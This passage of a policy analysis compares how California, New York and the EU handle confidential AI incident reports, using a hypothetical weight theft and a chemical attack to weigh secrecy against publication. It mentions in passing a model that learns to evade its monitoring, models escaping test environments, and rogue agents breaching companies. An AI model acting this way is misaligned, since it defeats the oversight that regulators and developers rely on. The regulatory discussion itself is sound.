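Neither is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Who may pass a report to whom

Without a national system, one government can learn from reports submitted to another only if the law lets the recipient share them. The three laws differ a good deal on this.

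| Confidential filing held by | To another US state | To the US federal government | To a foreign authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES: incident reports | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Cal OES: quarterly summaries | No express power | No express power | No express power |
| DFS office: incident reports and summaries | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI Office: company filings | Only under a confidentiality arrangement | Only under a confidentiality arrangement | Only under a confidentiality arrangement |

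California's list of permitted recipients for incident reports includes the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". In a California statute, that phrase most naturally means California's own agencies, so it probably doesn't cover New York's DFS office. The EU AI Office isn't on the list. Cal OES could argue that nothing in SB 53 forbids it from sending incident reports elsewhere, because the strict need-to-know rule applies only to reports about internal use. But the Legislature had little reason to write a list if the agency could send the reports to anyone.

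Sharing a report indirectly is easier to defend. Cal OES could give it to a federal agency, which could then decide whether to warn other states or foreign governments. SB 53 doesn't specify which federal agency should receive the report or restrict what the agency does with it. Federal rules govern public requests for the agency's copy.

New York's office has much more freedom. It can send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". That phrase easily covers Cal OES and probably covers the AI Office, although a developer could argue that legislators meant only American bodies. The factors the office may consider include ongoing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists wider access to incident reports as one of the RAISE Act's advantages over California's law.

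As a result, information can pass more easily from New York to California than the other way. If a developer's summary in New York described a model that had learned to evade its monitoring, the DFS office could send it to Cal OES the same day, but if the developer had given that detail only to California, Cal OES would have no clear authority to send it to New York. Illinois's law wouldn't help much, because its May text copies California's list of recipients for incident reports and doesn't mention sharing the summaries.

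### Across the Atlantic

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which also contains the general duty of confidentiality, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only with countries that have made a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. The exchange must also comply with international and trade agreements.

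The reference to third *countries* doesn't clearly fit American states, because California isn't a country, though Cal OES is a public authority within one. An arrangement with the US government that named the state offices would avoid the problem. One made directly with California might also work, if both sides accepted that a state agency could be a regulator of a third country.

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have no arrangement in force for exchanging confidential AI safety filings with the United States, California or New York. Governments do cooperate on technical matters. In 2024, for example, they launched an international network of AI safety institutes to collaborate on testing methods, but an agreement on how to test a model doesn't authorize anyone to share a company's incident report.

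The AI Office could still tell Cal OES that it had seen a new way for models to escape their test environments, as long as it didn't reveal a company's secrets. Article 78 also doesn't prevent authorities from issuing warnings. In an emergency, a short warning might be more useful than a full report, because a hospital's security staff, for example, need to know what to block rather than how a developer justified its safety margins.

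### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the newest promise to share information. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

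The call doesn't give any regulator new power to share. France can't relax the confidentiality rules in Article 78 by signing it, and nobody signed on behalf of Cal OES or the DFS office. The call's promises may matter more for the companies, because the confidentiality rules described here bind the authorities, not the developer that wrote the report. OpenAI, for example, could send the same account of an incident to all three offices at once.

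Regulators could make sharing confidential reports routine by asking developers for waivers. Competition authorities in different countries often ask merging companies for permission to discuss confidential files with one another, and companies often agree because it speeds up the review. Cal OES and the AI Office could ask for similar permission on their reporting forms. A developer might well agree, to avoid answering the same questions three times. It would have much less reason to agree if one authority was already investigating it and the others didn't yet know what had happened.

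## One incident under three laws, and how much should be published

A developer could send the same account of an incident to all three offices, but the laws won't always require it to. Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco sells a model in New York and the EU. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At 10 am on Wednesday 3 February 2027, its security team finds that an outsider has copied the model's weights. There is no sign that anyone has used the copy, and nobody has been hurt.

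In a second version of the story, the thief uses the copy to attack the controls of a water-treatment plant near Rotterdam. Chlorine gas escapes and damages a worker's lungs. At 10 am on Thursday 18 February, Dutch investigators tell the company that the attacker used its model.

| Law and version | Is a report due? | Deadline | Who reads it | What the public learns, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
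| California, nobody hurt | No | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| California, worker injured | Yes | 5 March | Cal OES, which may pass it to the Governor, legislators, state agencies or the federal government | At most, anonymized information in the summary due on 1 January 2028 |
| New York, nobody hurt | No | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| New York, worker injured | Yes | 10 am on 21 February | The DFS office, which may pass it to other government bodies | At most, anonymized information in the first annual report, due from 1 January 2028 |
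| EU, nobody hurt | Yes, under the Code | 8 February | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nothing that the law requires |
| EU, worker injured | Yes | 8 February for the theft, 5 March for the injury | The same | Nothing that the law requires |

The injury changes every answer in California and New York. In the EU it adds only a deadline, because the company has already reported the theft. If the thief were likely to attack another plant soon, the company would also have to warn an appropriate authority, which could be the Dutch police, by 10 am on 19 February under the American laws.

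### Why the theft alone is not reportable in America

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both count unauthorized access to weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, the theft wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized. For that, the model itself must have done something on the statutory list, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and here a human stole the weights.

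The company's next quarterly summary for California might not mention the theft either, since it covers only risks from internal use.

The EU's rule is far broader because the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers "access or transfer" of weights by an unauthorized actor. The company would therefore have to report an intruder who only opened the files. But a developer that hadn't signed the Code might not have to report the theft to the AI Office.

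In the second version, 15 days pass between the discovery of the theft and the call from the Dutch investigators. An early report to Cal OES might not have prevented the attack, but officials could have asked the company what the model was good at and warned the kinds of organizations it could threaten. The AI Office would have had the same opportunity from 8 February, and it is hard to see why only European officials should have that opportunity.

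American officials might hear about the theft in other ways. Hoefer reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. A publicly traded company may also have to tell investors about a serious breach. California could change its rule in 2027, but a new law is unlikely to be in force by February.

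### The case for confidentiality

A company that expects its report to become public has reason to write less or to decide that an event doesn't need reporting. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance, draws on medicine and aviation to argue that people report more when the system protects confidential business information and personal details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It points to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

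Neither paper measures how much confidentiality increases reporting. The best-known figures come from Danish air traffic control. In 2001, Denmark began requiring controllers to report safety incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected most people who reported promptly from punishment. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) gives a count of 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before.

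This is a huge increase, but it isn't clear how much came from confidentiality. Denmark introduced a legal duty to report and protection from punishment at the same time, and either could have had a large effect. The people reporting were also individual controllers worried about their careers, not companies with legal departments. SB 53 offers developers confidentiality without immunity, so California may receive less candid reports than Denmark did.

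*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models after training, cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. The European Commission has partly done so by saying that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says it isn't yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

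Hospitals provide some evidence about publication. *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas, Epstein et al., 2005) surveyed 203 hospital leaders in six American states. Sixty-nine percent expected a compulsory system without confidentiality to discourage people from reporting incidents even inside their own hospitals, and 79 percent expected it to encourage lawsuits. More than 80 percent wanted to keep hospitals' names confidential.

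The survey measured the opinions of leaders whose hospitals might be named, not how many incidents they reported. In states that already disclosed incidents, 22 percent of leaders were willing to release a hospital's name, compared with 4 to 6 percent elsewhere. Experience of publication may have made them less afraid of it, though most still opposed naming hospitals.

Security is a simpler argument for confidentiality. If the developer in San Francisco announced on 4 February that the thief got in through a contractor's account, other criminals could try the same route before the developer closed it. They might also try to buy the stolen copy. A rival could learn how the company trains or protects its models from a detailed report.

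These are good reasons to withhold technical details for a while, but much weaker reasons to keep the theft itself secret for a year, especially once the company has closed the route used in the theft and the police have the evidence.

### The case for publication

GovAI notes that several jurisdictions already required incident reports in 2026, but that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and companies that rogue agents had breached. It concludes from this that there are "important gaps in current reporting regimes", both in discovering incidents and in learning from them.

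Secrecy also makes it hard to check the regulator. Suppose Cal OES receives the report on the Rotterdam attack on 5 March, reviews it in July and does nothing. An outsider couldn't tell this from a thorough response. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 leaves enforcement to "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Journalists can do little to help enforce the law if they don't know that a report exists.

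Other developers and possible victims also need some of the information. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI harms, contrasts AI with aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and the US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a detailed public record of their findings. AI incident databases have no investigators and rely mainly on press reports. If the developer in San Francisco lost its weights through a contractor's account, seven competitors might have the same weakness and not know.

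There is evidence that disclosing a theft can reduce the harm that follows. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen personal data. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1 percent on average. The effect is modest, and people whose data is stolen have obvious ways to protect themselves, such as freezing their credit. A water company that hears about a stolen AI model has fewer, but it could at least check its most exposed systems.

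Leaving incidents out of public reports can also mislead readers. If Cal OES reported no incidents for 2027, many readers would conclude that nobody had stolen a frontier model, and in the first version of the story they would be wrong. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended "public-facing information sharing", and legislators repeated this phrase in SB 53's findings before making the incident reports confidential.

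The same phrase appears in the law beside a finding that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Publication can serve these aims only if readers can tell good news from a lack of information. As Americans for Responsible Innovation notes, the California report also warned that transparency alone isn't enough, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. A public summary that repeated a developer's account without checking it could have a similar effect.

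### What aviation keeps private

Both sides use aviation as their model, which is possible because it has two systems. Pilots can send confidential reports of mistakes and close calls to a NASA program, which removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. After a serious accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings, including the airline's name.

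Aviation rules therefore protect people who voluntarily report small problems, and they make serious accidents public. California and New York, by contrast, mostly don't require reports of near misses, and they keep reports confidential even when someone has died.

A controller who fears punishment can keep quiet about a close call that nobody else noticed, so offering confidentiality in exchange for the report makes sense. A developer has much less choice about reporting an injury that Dutch investigators have already traced to its model. Publishing an account of that incident would therefore discourage fewer reports, though it might still make the company more guarded about the cause.

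Aviation also separates accident investigators from both the airlines and the regulator. According to *Beyond Training*, without this separation operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them. None of the three AI laws sets up an independent investigator.

### Eight companies and one incident

California and New York have already chosen anonymized totals as a compromise. These work badly when there are very few companies and incidents, for example if New York's public list of large frontier developers had eight names and the Rotterdam attack were the only critical safety incident of 2027.

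| What Cal OES publishes in January 2028 | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| There was one critical safety incident | Almost nothing, since it could be any of four kinds and have happened at any frontier developer |
| It was a theft of weights that led to an injury | It was probably the Rotterdam attack, if the Dutch press has reported that the attacker used an AI model |
| The theft was in February | Which company it was, if only one developer made its customers change their access keys that month |

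No line in the table includes the company's name, but readers can identify the company from the third line by combining the summary with facts they already have.

Even the vaguest version may not hide the company's identity for long. Once the public knows that someone stole a frontier model, journalists will ask all eight companies whether it was theirs. The other seven have good reason to say truthfully that it wasn't, and their denials would identify the eighth. If all eight refuse to comment, seven remain under suspicion for another company's failure.

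Companies can also learn about one another from the summary. If it lists two incidents and a developer reported one of them, that developer knows a competitor had the other.

Statistical agencies routinely handle this problem by withholding small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't let researchers publish a count of patients between 1 and 10. If Cal OES applied this rule to each of the four kinds of incident, it would need at least 44 reports in a year, 11 of each kind, before it could publish all four counts. With four incidents a year, even the cumulative total wouldn't reach 11 until the third year. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends categories broad enough for each to contain "a sufficient number of reports", even though this means less detail, but no category is broad enough when there is only one incident.

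Combining California's figures with New York's wouldn't help, and could make matters worse, because a developer would usually report the same incident to both. If Cal OES left out the kind of incident and the DFS office left out the month, readers could learn both by comparing the two reports. The offices should agree on what to leave out before their reports come out in January 2028.

How much officials can publish depends on how strictly they read "anonymized", which neither statute defines. On a strict reading, nobody should be able to identify the company even with outside knowledge, which leaves almost nothing to put in the summary. On a looser reading, officials only have to remove names and obvious clues. The looser reading is reasonable because neither law lists a company's reputation among the things that the summaries must not compromise. A company whose stolen model injured someone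 also has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a patient whose illness would be exposed, which is a harm that medical data rules exist to prevent.

### Publishing the number of filings

The least risky improvement would be to publish how many documents each office receives. If eight large developers each filed a summary every three months, Cal OES would receive 32 a year. A published total of 27 would lead people to ask about the other five. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as a developer filing on a slower schedule, so Cal OES could also publish the number it expected under the schedules developers gave it.

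For incidents, the useful figures are how many reports officials received, how many they reviewed, and how many they decided didn't qualify. If the office had received three reports and reviewed one, but published only "one incident", legislators couldn't see that it was behind. None of these figures reveals how a thief got in or how a company trains its models. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to publish them, but its limits on access protect the reports, and a count would rarely reveal anything in them.

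In the version without an injury, Cal OES would correctly publish a count of zero, because developers don't have to report thefts that hurt nobody. It should explain this beside the number. Breaking down the count by company would be a mistake, because the developer that reports most carefully could look like the most dangerous one.

### Fixed contents for public summaries

A list of required contents would make it harder for an office to publish a vague paragraph in an embarrassing year. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that standardized reports use categories instead of narrative text, and gives VERIS, a shared vocabulary for describing security incidents, as an example.

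The entry should mostly contain facts about the failure rather than the company. For the Rotterdam attack, it might record that the attack came through a contractor's account, the weights were not encrypted, one person was injured, the report was filed on time, and the weakness was repaired. These facts would help other developers more than the month or the model's name would, and would identify the company less.

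If each entry had the same fields, readers could also see when officials had left one blank and ask why. New York's DFS office can probably require some of this by rule. Cal OES could adopt its own template for the annual summary, but a later director could drop it unless the Legislature put the list into law.

A fixed list of contents doesn't solve the small-numbers problem, because if there is only one incident a year, even five short entries describe a single company's incident. The entries are still worth having if the state accepts the looser reading of "anonymized".

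### Publishing later

Delayed release avoids the problem by naming the company only once anonymity matters less. A law could require companies
to be named in a fuller account published 12 months after the incident, which would be February 2028 for the theft in the example. By then the company should have closed the route the thief used, and officials could remove anything that would still help attackers.

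The delay in publication works well for a flaw that a company can repair. It works less well for stolen weights, because the thief still has them a year later. But a stolen model becomes less valuable as public models catch up, so there is less reason to keep the theft secret as time passes.

An account published in February is too late to help someone who could have protected a water plant the previous March. If publication is delayed, the people who could prevent harm therefore need private warnings in the meantime. Other governments would also have to wait for evidence they could use, and Congress may vote on AI bills well before a report from 2027 is published.

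A company might also fear delayed publication of a report as much as immediate publication, because victims could use the report in a lawsuit either way. Denmark avoided this by protecting people from punishment. California could instead ask developers on the reporting form whether they consent to later publication. Some would agree, particularly if they had handled the incident well, so the public would see a flattering selection of reports. Requiring publication would be fairer, but it would almost certainly need new legislation.

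### Letting experts read what the public can't

Outside experts could also read the confidential filings and publish their conclusions. The EU's scientific panel could do this if the AI Office shared the companies' reports with it. A published opinion could have a confidential annex for the companies' secrets, much as competition authorities often publish a decision with the secrets removed and keep the full version confidential.

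In California, three experts might read all 32 quarterly summaries and report that in six of them the evidence didn't support the company's conclusion, without having to say which six. Anonymity would work better here than in the annual incident summary, because readers would find it harder to identify the companies behind six of 32 summaries from eight companies than the company behind a single accident. If the experts also reported whether Cal OES had noticed the same weaknesses, their review would partly answer the complaint that nobody can check the regulator.

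California has begun to build a pool of such people. The governor ordered agencies to fast-track two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law gives them a right to read what developers send Cal OES, and SB 53's need-to-know rule would still limit access to the quarterly summaries. Cal OES could try hiring a few experts as staff or consultants, but an expert who depends on the agency for work may be reluctant to criticize it in public.

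Readers would have to trust the experts' judgment without seeing the evidence, as they already must with much of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. The experts could make their judgment easier to trust by publishing their questions and their standard for a convincing answer before reading the files. A developer would then know what its next summary had to contain, and outsiders could object if the standard was too low.
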